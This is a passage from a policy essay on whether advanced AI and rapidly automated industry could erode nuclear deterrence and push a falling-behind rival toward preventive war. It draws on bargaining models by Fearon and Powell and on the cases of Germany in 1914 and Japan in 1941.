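A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it will destroy all 200 only 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per target, it will succeed 82 percent of the time. But nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real forces, so the attacker has no good way to know which figure is right. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds reliably.

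Attacking the communications that carry a launch order would probably gain only some time. Governments can also isolate those systems from other networks more strictly than they do now.

The target can make all this harder through deception. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from many sensors into a reliable picture of forces that are trying to hide. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would make the problem worse. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, describes them as systems that combine AI-made fakes, false signals and radar deception. Each decoy has to work only once, for the length of the attack, and the attacker has to see through nearly all of them. Still, a state far behind in AI might build decoys that its rival's software could recognise, and it would not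 find out until too late. Geist thinks AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never exposes the forces that would retaliate.

Fearon thinks stopping the weapons after launch would be even harder. Missiles can change course in flight or travel with decoys. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could deliver bombs by sea or smuggle them in, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. If new sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, governments could move their missile submarines into large lakes.

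Fearon concedes that AGI's most important military effects may come from whoever uses it to make their arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's, which is the advantage automated production capacity would give. But he adds that even an amazing arms industry would not let its owner take over North Korea, or coerce it to any great extent.

### If interceptors became cheaper than missiles

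In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than impossible. The attacker must prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survives. Its leaders must also overcome their aversion to using nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI.

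Pimpale argues that AI could make rockets and satellites cheaper even without better robots, because much of the price pays for engineers and office staff, whose work AI could do. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold reduction would have to come from cheaper production and cheaper parts. Pimpale expects some of that, since the price of many parts also pays largely for engineering. An industry without human workers would reduce costs much further.

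His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence must spend $10 for every dollar the attacker spends. If interceptors fall to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defence need spend only 10 cents. A billion dollars then buys either 1,000 missiles or 10,000 interceptors, enough for ten shots at each missile.

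According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, American interceptors now have a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. At that rate, ten independent shots would all miss only about once in 3,000 times. But if each missile releases ten objects that all look like warheads, ten interceptors allow only one shot at each object, and 45 percent of the objects get through. Taking ten shots at every object would require 100 interceptors per missile. Those would cost $10 million, which would again put the defence at a ten-to-one cost disadvantage.

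The defence can avoid the decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. For that it needs interceptors in orbit, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. In the longer essay, Pimpale supposes that it might take 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten that a submarine fires from the same place. He thinks 100,000 might cost about $20 billion, half of it for launching them. (At today's launch prices, that half alone would come to about $160 billion.)

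A superpower could afford either sum. But on the lower estimate, each additional missile fired from that place would cost the defence another $2 billion. Real long-range missiles cost much more than $1 million, but even at $100 million apiece, the defence would spend twenty times as much as the attacker. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's, gives a lower figure of more than 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, and many times that for a faster-burning modern missile.

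Pimpale accepts that no such defence is likely to stop an intact arsenal. In his scheme, it only has to stop the few dozen missiles that survive a first strike, so the scheme depends on finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers.

China, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 20 missile submarines, but an attacker that missed even one could leave its rival with dozens of warheads. Pimpale expects the attacker to combine several methods of finding them. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers can reach some way into the water in clear weather, and underwater drones might follow a submarine once another method had found it. He admits that several of these methods have hard physical limits and that none would be decisive alone. He also cites Stefanick, who concluded in a 2025 study that submarines would gain more than their hunters from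 the next 20 years of technology, but replies that AI might help one side much more than the other.

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and Pimpale thinks satellites could locate most of those that had left. The United States has no mobile launchers and relies more heavily on its submarines.

### What money can and cannot overcome

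Pimpale's steps differ in how far a richer attacker could simply buy its way past the obstacles.

| Step | What limits the attacker | What the other side could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines at sea | Partly physics: radar sees only the surface, and cloud blocks lasers | Patrol in waters its navy can guard; build more submarines, in five to seven years |
| Find mobile launchers | Mostly the cost of satellites, though steep valleys hide some launchers | Dig tunnels and build decoys, fairly quickly |
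| Stop missiles soon after launch | The number of interceptors, and the years it takes to build and launch them | Build more missiles and fire them together |
| Tell warheads from decoys in space | Partly physics: without air, light and heavy objects follow the same path | Make better decoys |
| Do everything at once | Complexity, and the lack of any real test | Use more sites and keep forces on higher alert |

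A state with a large enough industry can overcome a cost limit even if the cost ratio stays unfavorable. In the example of yearly doubling, the rising state has ten times its rival's output after about three and a half years. If both spend the same share of output on this contest, the rising state can then spend ten dollars to counter each dollar its rival spends on missiles. A ratio of a hundred to one, which good decoys might produce, would protect the declining state for about seven years. It could gain a few more by moving money from other uses into missiles. The slow start that Binder expects of an automated economy would lengthen all these periods. Greater output does not overcome physical limits in the same way, since buying more satellites does not help them see through clouds.

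Automated factories would also help with what Pimpale considers the greatest technical uncertainty, which is whether anyone could mass-produce hundreds of thousands of interceptors on schedule. He is fairly confident that AI could design a cheap interceptor, but less confident about production, because much manufacturing skill exists only in workers' heads. A country that had already automated its industry would have solved most of that problem.

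Much then depends on which side can build faster. Pimpale thinks a state with a large lead in AI might develop a way to find submarines in two to four years and an adequate missile defence in three to five. A rival that waited until it saw the satellites going up could not build new submarines in time. It would have to rely on tunnels, decoys, more missiles and higher alert, though higher alert makes an accidental launch more likely. Pimpale expects the leader to counter these measures faster than its rival can think of new ones.

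*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. It argues that Russia is more vulnerable because it will probably fall behind economically, as are the smaller nuclear powers because they have fewer warheads to hide.

For the first several years of an industrial explosion, Fearon's argument looks stronger. The attacker would need an enormous and untested operation to work almost perfectly, because its victim needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. After a decade of very unequal growth, the argument would be much less certain. According to an article in Lawfare, the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, but states will take large risks to preserve deterrence if it is in danger. Bombing a rival's factories early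 could be one of those risks.

### Harms short of conquest

A government can have good reason to fear a rival that will never invade it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which a state would be almost certain to win, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would win with negligible losses. Delaney thinks that even an attack planned with the help of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field, might leave the defender dozens of warheads for retaliation. The attacker might therefore be able to win the war but unwilling to accept the damage from retaliation.

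Disputed territory is a more likely target. A state will threaten nuclear war to save its capital, but the threat is harder to believe over an island or a border province. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize such places, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He mentions that China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AGI would eventually help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves. If he is right, large stocks of cheap drones would also help a declining state hold its territory, as long as it built them in time.

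The declining state's allies might worry before it did. Those without nuclear weapons may depend on its promise to fight for them, which is easier to believe when it can win without using nuclear weapons. As the rising state's conventional forces outgrew everyone else's, keeping that promise would increasingly require the declining state to risk its own cities to defend its allies' cities. Some allies might come to terms with the rising state, and the declining state could lose bases and markets without a war.

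*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a much stronger state might also make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This is dangerous because nobody can tell in advance which demand will lead to war. Economic pressure is safer but less dependable. China has some influence over North Korea because the North depends heavily on Chinese trade, yet the North has kept its nuclear weapons. A rising state that could carry out a disarming attack would have far more leverage, and Pimpale thinks it might never need to attack.

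A declining state could suffer any of these losses even if its nuclear weapons remained safe. It is less clear that the state would start a war to avoid these losses, because the rising state's own nuclear weapons protect its factories.

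## When a shift in power makes attack the better choice

A government that expects to lose ground to a rival can try to make a deal instead of starting a war. The rival should want a deal too, because its half-built factories are still easy to bomb. An explanation of a preventive strike therefore has to show why the two governments could not find terms that both preferred to fighting, as well as what the declining state had to fear.

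### Why a better deal nearly always exists

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle of why wars happen with two players who have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, which is the $50 expected prize minus the $20 cost. Many splits give both players more than $30, and both would do better with any of these than with a fight.

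Even if one side is stronger, there are always deals that both sides prefer to war, as long as war costs something. Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two states *c*_A and *c*_B, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B, so a stronger state can demand more. The bargaining surplus is what they save by not fighting, *c*_A + *c*_B. Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, and that they can divide the prize or make up for an uneven division with money.

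Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational governments go to war. One is that each side may know things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and may have reason to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they would like, but one would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

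A rising state would promise to keep its demands modest in ten years if its rival agreed not to attack now. But by then it will be stronger and able to get more by demanding more. Its rival can foresee this and knows that no court or police force will hold the rising state to its word, so it has very little reason to rely on the promise.

Fearon thinks a declining state attacks mostly because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. The more common explanation is that it fears a later attack, but he points out that war will still be destructive then, so the stronger state would rather demand what it wants than fight for it. In his example, the 1991 Gulf War, if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to put heavy pressure on the United States, which needed oil, without going on to invade it. A rising state could gain similar leverage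 from having far more factories.

This can happen even when neither government wants a war and each understands the other perfectly, as in Fearon's model. He describes how, before 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria would have less reason to fear its growing army. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one.

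The rising state can hand over part of what it has today, which is better than a promise. It could also give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting a rival take territory to balance their own gains. But if the rising state keeps growing, it can hand over only what it has now, and that may be less than its rival expects to lose.

### Powell's condition

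*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make every peaceful deal fail. In its simplest example, two states share a prize worth 1 every year forever, such as the income from a disputed region. The rising state would win a war with probability *p* this year and *p* + *D* from next year onwards. The winner takes the whole prize for good, but the fighting permanently destroys a share *d* of it. Both states care almost as much about later years as about this one.

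The condition for an attack then follows in a few steps.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and then receives 1 − *d* a year. On average that is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year.
2. If it waits, the rising state will be able to fight next year and expect (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) a year. The rising state will therefore accept no less than that in any later deal.
3. From next year on, the declining state can get at most 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*). The rising state could also let it have the entire prize this year, but a single year hardly matters to a very patient state.
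4. So the declining state attacks if (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*).
5. The terms with *p* cancel out, which leaves *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the declining state loses by passing up its better chance of winning. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the part of the prize that fighting would destroy. If the loss is larger than the surplus, the rising state cannot prevent an attack even by giving the declining state the whole surplus.

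Dividing both sides by 1 − *d* gives the smallest rise in the chance of winning that makes attack worthwhile. This rise is about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the prize and 0.25 if war destroys a fifth.

Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive wars. When striking first is a big advantage, a government that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as economic growth does.

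### An illustration with factories

Applying this to automated production capacity requires an assumption about how capacity affects the chance of winning a war. In a simple illustration, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' total capacity. The two start with equal capacity, then one state's capacity doubles every year while the other's stays the same.

The rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.50 to 0.67 after one year and 0.80 after two. If the two states bargain once a year, the first year's rise of 0.17 makes attack worthwhile if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but not if it destroys a fifth. If they bargain only every two years, the rise is 0.30, and attack is worthwhile in both cases.

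| Time between bargains | Rising state's chance of winning at the end | Rise (*D*) | Attack is worthwhile if war destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 2 years | 0.80 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 5 years | 0.97 | 0.47 | 32% |

If the two states are equally likely to win at first, the rising state's chance of winning can increase by at most 0.5. Under Powell's condition, no growth rate then justifies an attack if war would destroy more than a third of the prize. If the rising state starts with no chance of winning, the limit is half the prize.

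Ordinary economic growth gives a rival much less reason to attack. If two countries start out equal and one's capacity grows by 3 percent in a year while the other's stays the same, the growing country's chance of winning a war rises by less than 0.01. Attacking first would be worthwhile for the other country only if war destroyed less than 1 percent of the prize. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts that are both large and rapid "exceedingly rare". Capacity that doubled every year would be far outside the range of past cases that anyone could use to test the theory.

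The numbers also depend on how soon the declining state can match its rival's growth rate. If it starts doubling every year one year after its rival does, the rising state's chance of winning levels off at 0.67. With a two-year delay, it levels off at 0.80.

### What the numbers depend on

The thresholds in the table vary enormously with the time between bargains, which the theory does not specify. It might be the few weeks diplomats need to work out a new concession, or the year or more a military staff needs to prepare another chance to attack. With monthly bargaining, no single month brings a shift large enough to justify war unless the war would be almost painless.

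That would be more reassuring if governments only looked one month ahead. A declining state that can see five years of losses coming will add them up. Powell's steps can be repeated for a longer period by asking what the rising state could win by fighting after *n* years, when its chance has grown to *p*ₙ. Let δ be the weight that both states give to a year's income when it comes one year later. Peace cannot last for *n* years if

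(1 − *d*)(δⁿ*p*ₙ − *p*) > *d*

and the number of bargains struck along the way makes no difference. With δ at 0.95, two states that start as equals cannot stay at peace if war destroys less than about 21 percent of the prize and one of them doubles every year. The condition is easiest to meet when they look four years ahead. Patience therefore matters as well as speed. With the same δ, a rival that merely grows 3 percent a year faster never meets the condition, because the states discount the future faster than the chance of winning rises.

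Whether attack is the better choice also depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. In Powell's example the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the whole bargaining surplus. Fearon lets the rising state make the demands, which seems more natural once it is the stronger side. The declining state then gets no more than it could by fighting, so it has much less reason to wait. Suppose two states are equal, war destroys a tenth of the prize, and δ is 0.95. If the declining state sets the terms, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by 0.14 in a year to make attack worthwhile. If the rising state sets them, an increase of 0.03 is enough, or about 0.05 if war destroys a third of the prize. Above the limit of a third, the rising state could always keep the peace by offering enough, but attack can still be worthwhile if it offers less.

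The link between factories and victory is the weakest part of the illustration. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the usual measure of relative military power, a ratio of the two sides' capabilities, predicts the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. Benmelech and Monteiro's results, extrapolated to a tenfold difference in military spending, would put *D* at only 0.065, so war would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than about 6 percent of the prize. Against a rival whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack, *D* might be close to zero for years and *d* would be very large.

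The case for attack also depends on how long the damage lasts. Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is trivial to a patient state weighing it against an endless future. Powell considers it more natural to assume that war destroys a share of all future benefits. An automated industry might make Fearon's version more realistic for factories, which robots could rebuild within a few years, but the people killed in destroyed cities could not be replaced.

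The income at stake would also grow, although both models keep it fixed. If it doubles every year, anything the rising state can hand over today is small compared with what it will be able to take later, so it becomes harder to offer enough to prevent an attack. On the other hand, a small share of a vastly richer world might be very comfortable. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that rivals would much rather share in the abundance that superintelligent AI could bring than risk nuclear war, if they could trust the leader to share it. The commitment problem would be severe here, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break any agreement and the rest of the world could do little about it. Countries normally punish a broken treaty by trading and cooperating less with the state that broke it, but that would matter little to a country that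 no longer needed them.

In Powell's model, war settles the contest permanently, which an air raid on a robot factory probably would not do. If the raid delayed the rising state by only two years, the declining state would suffer many of the harms of war without winning what the two states were fighting over.

### Slow shifts and delayed wars

A slow shift in power can also be dangerous. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang argue that war is more likely when a power shift is larger, faster, more probable or more persistent. A state that loses a little power every year may have as much to fear as one that loses a lot at once, if its leaders care enough about the future. If they discount the future by only 1 percent a year, even a rival that grows 3 percent a year faster could give them a reason to fight, but only if the war would destroy less than about 3 percent of what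 the two states are fighting over.

When a shift in power starts slowly, war may come later. Suppose that two equal states discount the future by 5 percent a year, that war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and that they will fight at some point. In the first year the rising state's capacity grows by only 10 percent, so its chance of winning goes from 0.50 to 0.52. If it gives up between 86 and 96 percent of that year's prize, both states do better by waiting a year than by fighting at once, because they avoid a year of destruction and the declining state loses little of its military advantage. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by more than about 0.03 in that year, the declining state would do better to attack at once, even if it were offered the whole of that year's prize.

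This closely matches Binder's picture of automated industry, in which several years of heavy construction come before total output rises sharply. The rising state could keep the peace for a time by making large concessions during those years. But its opponent would be most tempted to attack just before growth took off, so years of successful diplomacy would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

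Powell also gives a reason to attack that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a war that removed the rival would end the expense. In the model, at least one side prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides together spend on arms. If each spends 5 percent of their combined resources, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed less than 10 percent to an endless arms race. The advantage of preparing and striking first would raise that threshold.

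In 1953, when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of staying far enough ahead went on indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but doubted that the country could afford it forever. The United States paid for deterrence and did not attack. A state that had to match an industry that doubled every year would find deterrence much harder to afford, because its rival could force it to spend more while spending little itself.

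### Borrowing against future strength

The rising state in these models will be rich later but needs to pay the declining state now. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, it can borrow the money. It sells bonds to lenders outside the dispute, gives the proceeds to the declining state, and repays the lenders after it has grown stronger.

The rising state could borrow large sums against its future share. In one of the paper's examples, the states discount the future by about 5 percent a year, war costs half of one year's prize, and the rising state would have an even chance of winning after the shift. Its future share is then worth about nine times the current year's prize, so a model without borrowing leaves out nine-tenths of what it might be able to offer.

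Borrowing prevents only some wars in the model, mainly because lenders worry that a borrower whose power doesn't rise as expected may have too little income to repay them. Krainin and colleagues conclude that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one of the same average size. For example, a certain rise of 0.10 in a state's chance of winning and a one-in-four chance of a rise of 0.40 have the same average, so the declining state would need the same payment to stay at peace in either case. But in the second case, three out of four borrowers would fail to grow stronger, so lenders might refuse to lend. Krainin and colleagues suggest this might help explain why nuclear programmes provoke more conflict than purchases of ordinary weapons.

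Automated industry could belong to either type, depending on how developed it is. Before anyone knows whether robots can run a whole economy, a national programme to build one is unlikely to succeed but would bring extreme gains if it did. Lenders would be cautious just as the declining state's leaders were starting to worry. Once the factories worked and earned money, lending against them would be much safer, but by then the declining state might have only a year or two left in which an attack could succeed.

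High interest rates make war more likely in the model, because borrowing becomes more expensive and lenders have better uses for their money. The published version, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), presents evidence that higher interest on government debt made war more likely between pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. An industrial explosion would probably raise rates a lot, because someone who could double their money in a year by investing in robot factories would want a similar return on a loan meant to keep the peace.

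Two of the model's assumptions also fit this case badly. The first is that the borrower always repays if it can, which Krainin and colleagues call a stark simplification. They justify it by saying that a state that defaulted would lose access to later loans, but a state that had outgrown the rest of the world might not need any. The second is that the lenders are outsiders. They show that loans cannot rule out war if they come from states that the same conflict could draw in. In a contest between the two largest economies, outsiders might not have enough money to make a difference.

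### When the rival's intentions are unclear

The analysis so far assumes that each government knows what the other wants. In reality, a declining state may not know whether its rival would use its new strength to dominate the region or only wants to get rich. A hostile rival has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour alone reveals little about its aims. Some scholars have concluded that this uncertainty often makes preventive war unavoidable, even between states whose aims do not clash.

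Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, disagrees. In his model, the declining state hedges by partly containing its rival, whether or not the rival cooperates. If good behaviour brought full trust and open trade, a hostile state would gain much by pretending to be friendly. Hedging reduces that reward, so a hostile state is more likely to stop pretending and take what it can get now. A state that keeps cooperating is then more likely to be friendly. In the model, this gives the declining state enough confidence to avoid war even when the shift in power is large. War remains a reasonable choice only if the declining state knows the two sides' aims conflict.

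Restricting exports of advanced chips or robot parts might work similarly. It would also slow the rival down, but it could convince a friendly rival that it faced an enemy. The model allows for some of this harm, since even states with compatible aims end up in limited competition.

Yoder is more cautious in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), where he argues that reassurance is possible but harder than earlier models suggested. Cooperation by a state that is still weak may be weak evidence of how it will act when it is less constrained. Showing determination is easier, because others expect a state to become more willing to fight as it gets stronger. Even a peaceful government might refuse to slow its own factories to calm a rival, because it would fall behind if the rival did not do the same. A single friendly act may also be hard to interpret. The United States already knows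 that its aims conflict with China's over Taiwan, for example, but is much less certain what China would do elsewhere with greater economic power.

A declining state can also go further than restricting trade without starting a full war. Schram (2020) models a state that can use low-level conflict, which he calls "hassling", to slow its rival's growth. Sabotaging factories would be one form of it. Schram finds that being better at hassling can leave the declining state worse off, because the rising state, which cannot tell how much growth its rival will tolerate, changes its behaviour in response. An option between acceptance and war therefore does not reliably make the situation safer.

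### Whether leaders think like this

One could object that no leader has ever calculated *d*/(1 − *d*) before ordering an attack. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy traces the motive to what leaders perceive and fear, which can differ greatly from the real balance of power. Leaders might miss a shift altogether. One of Delaney's readers expects that even superintelligent AI would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses spreading too gradually to cause alarm. The same could be true of automated factories that made cars and washing machines.

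Historical work gives the objection some support. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder examined four cases of declining great powers. Their behaviour largely fitted his models, but their leaders seemed mostly unaware that opposing or accommodating a rival could help them learn its intentions. Fearon makes a similar admission about a different part of the theory. If leaders updated their beliefs sensibly, a rival's refusal to back down in a crisis should sometimes make them think they were less likely to win a war, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned that way.

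Powell shows that a ruling group may choose war because victory would help it stay in office, even when the balance of power between the countries is stable. Suppose the group takes 90 percent of its country's gains while in office and 10 percent when out of it. It has a 50 percent chance of staying in office if it makes a deal, and an 80 percent chance if it fights and wins. Against an equally strong opponent, it would reject every deal the opponent could reasonably offer if war destroyed less than about 19 percent of the prize.

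Fearon replies to the general objection that we can't tell how much irrationality or domestic politics contributes to war until we know what sensible governments would do. On this view, the models serve more to identify when no peaceful deal exists than to describe how leaders think. If leaders fight even though a deal exists, something else must explain the war. But calmer leaders and better diplomacy might not prevent a war when there is no deal to be found.

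The reply seems right, but the thresholds still can't reliably predict when a state will attack. Leaders would have to estimate both the power shift and the damage from a war, and an error in either could change their decision. In the factory illustration with yearly bargaining, a government that thought war would destroy a tenth of the prize would see a good reason to attack in the first year. If war would really destroy a fifth, the rising state could still have kept the peace by making concessions.

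## Whether states have gone to war over a rival's industrial growth

Two wars come closest to the situation in these models. In 1914 German generals feared the army and railways that a recovering Russia was building. In 1941 Japanese leaders feared American shipbuilding while their own oil was running out. In both countries, leaders said in private that their chances would be worse in two or three years. Historians still disagree about how much that belief influenced the decision to fight.

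### Germany and Russia in 1914

Russia's military power collapsed after Japan defeated it in 1905, but recovered quickly. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces the recovery partly to a run of good harvests after 1909, which calmed the countryside and filled the treasury. The government spent much of the money on its armed forces. A reorganisation in 1910 let the army reach wartime strength faster. In December 1913 Russia agreed with France on new railways that by 1917 or 1918 would carry its troops to the front up to 30 percent faster. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination at Sarajevo, the Russian parliament gave final approval to a "Great Programme" to enlarge the army over four years. Russia had about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million, so it had far more men left to train.

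Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to send most of its army against France while Russia was still assembling its troops. Faster Russian trains would leave less time to beat France. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, German military leaders were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to win a war on two fronts.

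Germany worried less about Russia's factories than about the size of its army and how quickly it could mobilise. Russia's economic growth mattered because it paid for the soldiers and the railways that carried them. Germany made more than 17 million tonnes of steel in 1913, and Russia less than 5 million. Stevenson estimates that equipment took less than a quarter of army budgets on the Continent, because governments were mostly competing to train more men and mobilise them sooner.

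At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called war unavoidable and said that the sooner it came the better. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the historians Fritz Fischer and Imanuel Geiss found a surge of German newspaper articles warning that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany struck first. On the day of the Kaiser's meeting, an admiral had asked the chancellor for a press campaign, so the articles may show what officials wanted the public to think as much as what they thought themselves. But the general staff gave similar warnings in its internal papers. Stevenson cites one from 4 July 1914 titled "The growing power of Russia".

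The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a visitor in February 1918, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war" (quoted in Jarausch 1969, *The Illusion of Limited War*). He said the generals had thought Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to two years later. By the time of this conversation, the army's leaders had forced him out of office, so he had some reason to share the blame with them.

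Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, calls the political scientist Dale Copeland the clearest exponent of the view that Germany started the war to stop Russia's rise. Vasquez himself applies a stricter test, under which a war is preventive only if fear of decline was its main cause and any other causes were clearly secondary. He looks to Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia for a different explanation. Stevenson stresses the increasingly acute diplomatic crises from 1905 onwards, which made parliaments willing to pay for bigger armies. He finds no conclusive evidence that Germany rearmed to start a general war, although its leaders were considering the option from at least 1912. The encyclopedia article *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy* also cites a militaristic culture and the hope of turning domestic protest against foreign enemies.

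According to a review on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's war was preventive but finds that Russian and French leaders were thinking in much the same way. Two alliances cannot both be losing ground to each other by the same measure, so some of these leaders had probably misread the trend. Fear of Russia's growth seems to have made Germany more willing to risk war, but Germany probably would not have attacked in 1914 without a crisis in the Balkans and an ally that wanted to fight there.

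### Japan and the United States in 1941

Record (2009) notes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and much of it had not yet turned to making weapons. In late 1941 Japan's navy had 70 percent of the tonnage of the American navy. Japanese planners projected that the figure would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. They were counting ships that Congress had already approved, including 18 aircraft carriers and 115 destroyers under the Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940. On these projections, the American navy would double in size relative to Japan's about every two and a half years.

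Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that anyone who had seen Detroit's car factories and the oil fields of Texas knew that Japan could not win a naval race with the United States.

Japan had been the faster builder until then. Between 1936 and 1941 it expanded its army from 20 divisions to 50 and its air squadrons from 50 to 150, according to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, part of the US Army's official history. By the end of 1941 Japan had mobilised so completely that people hardly noticed the move to total war. It had little left to add just as the United States was starting to build up. The projected loss was also small in the first year and much larger in the next two, which fits the prediction that a declining state is most tempted to attack just before its rival's growth takes off.

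What made the matter urgent was oil. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japan's assets. Britain and the Netherlands did the same. Japan lost 80 percent of its oil supply and had stocks for 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it fought a large campaign. Record quotes several leaders on what this meant:

- Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the national planning board, said in September that Japan's power was "declining day by day" and that its liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilians.
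- Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, feared in November that if Japan did nothing, it would sink to "a third-class nation" within two or three years.
- Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, warned that same month that the balance of arms would get worse with time, and that the gap in air power would widen especially fast.

The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. Soon after the freeze, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. Morton reports that Nagano advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the Americans. By September Nagano was arguing that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so had to fight. Ministers were still divided on 12 October, when the foreign minister said there was room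 for an agreement, according to records in the Japanese archive JACAR. Tojo, then war minister, would not consider withdrawing from China, and the government fell within days.

Copeland (2011), in *A Tragic Choice*, describes Japan's attack on the United States as a desperate preventive war. He argues that the trade barriers of the Depression had threatened to cut Japan off from raw materials, and that its leaders came to see fighting now as the lesser of two evils. Record agrees that they believed time was against them, and thinks they were right. But he attributes the decision to pride and the threat of economic ruin, made worse by misjudgement on both sides. American officials thought no rational Japanese government would attack a country so much stronger, and many Japanese leaders thought Americans were too soft for a long war.

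Other accounts focus on the Japanese government. Hotta's *Japan 1941* describes a dysfunctional political system in which the army and navy competed and military leaders answered to both the cabinet and the emperor. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of the book, highlights the hardliners' argument that giving up China would dishonour the sacrifices Japan had already made there. The historian John Dower (2023) calls the attack a "war of choice" that Japan's leaders presented as a necessity.

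The embargo makes the case hard to classify, because Japan's most rapid loss of strength in 1941 came from American sanctions, not American growth. The United States would have restored trade if Japan had left China and Indochina. Record points out that Japan would then have had to give up its hopes of dominating East Asia, and that nothing would have stopped the Americans from demanding that it leave Manchuria and Korea as well. The fear of such further demands is a commitment problem. President Roosevelt had predicted in October 1940 that cutting off oil would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. He wanted only a limited embargo, but when he discovered in August 1941 that all oil exports had stopped, he let the ban stand. Nobody can tell whether Japan would have gone to war over the shipbuilding figures without the embargo.

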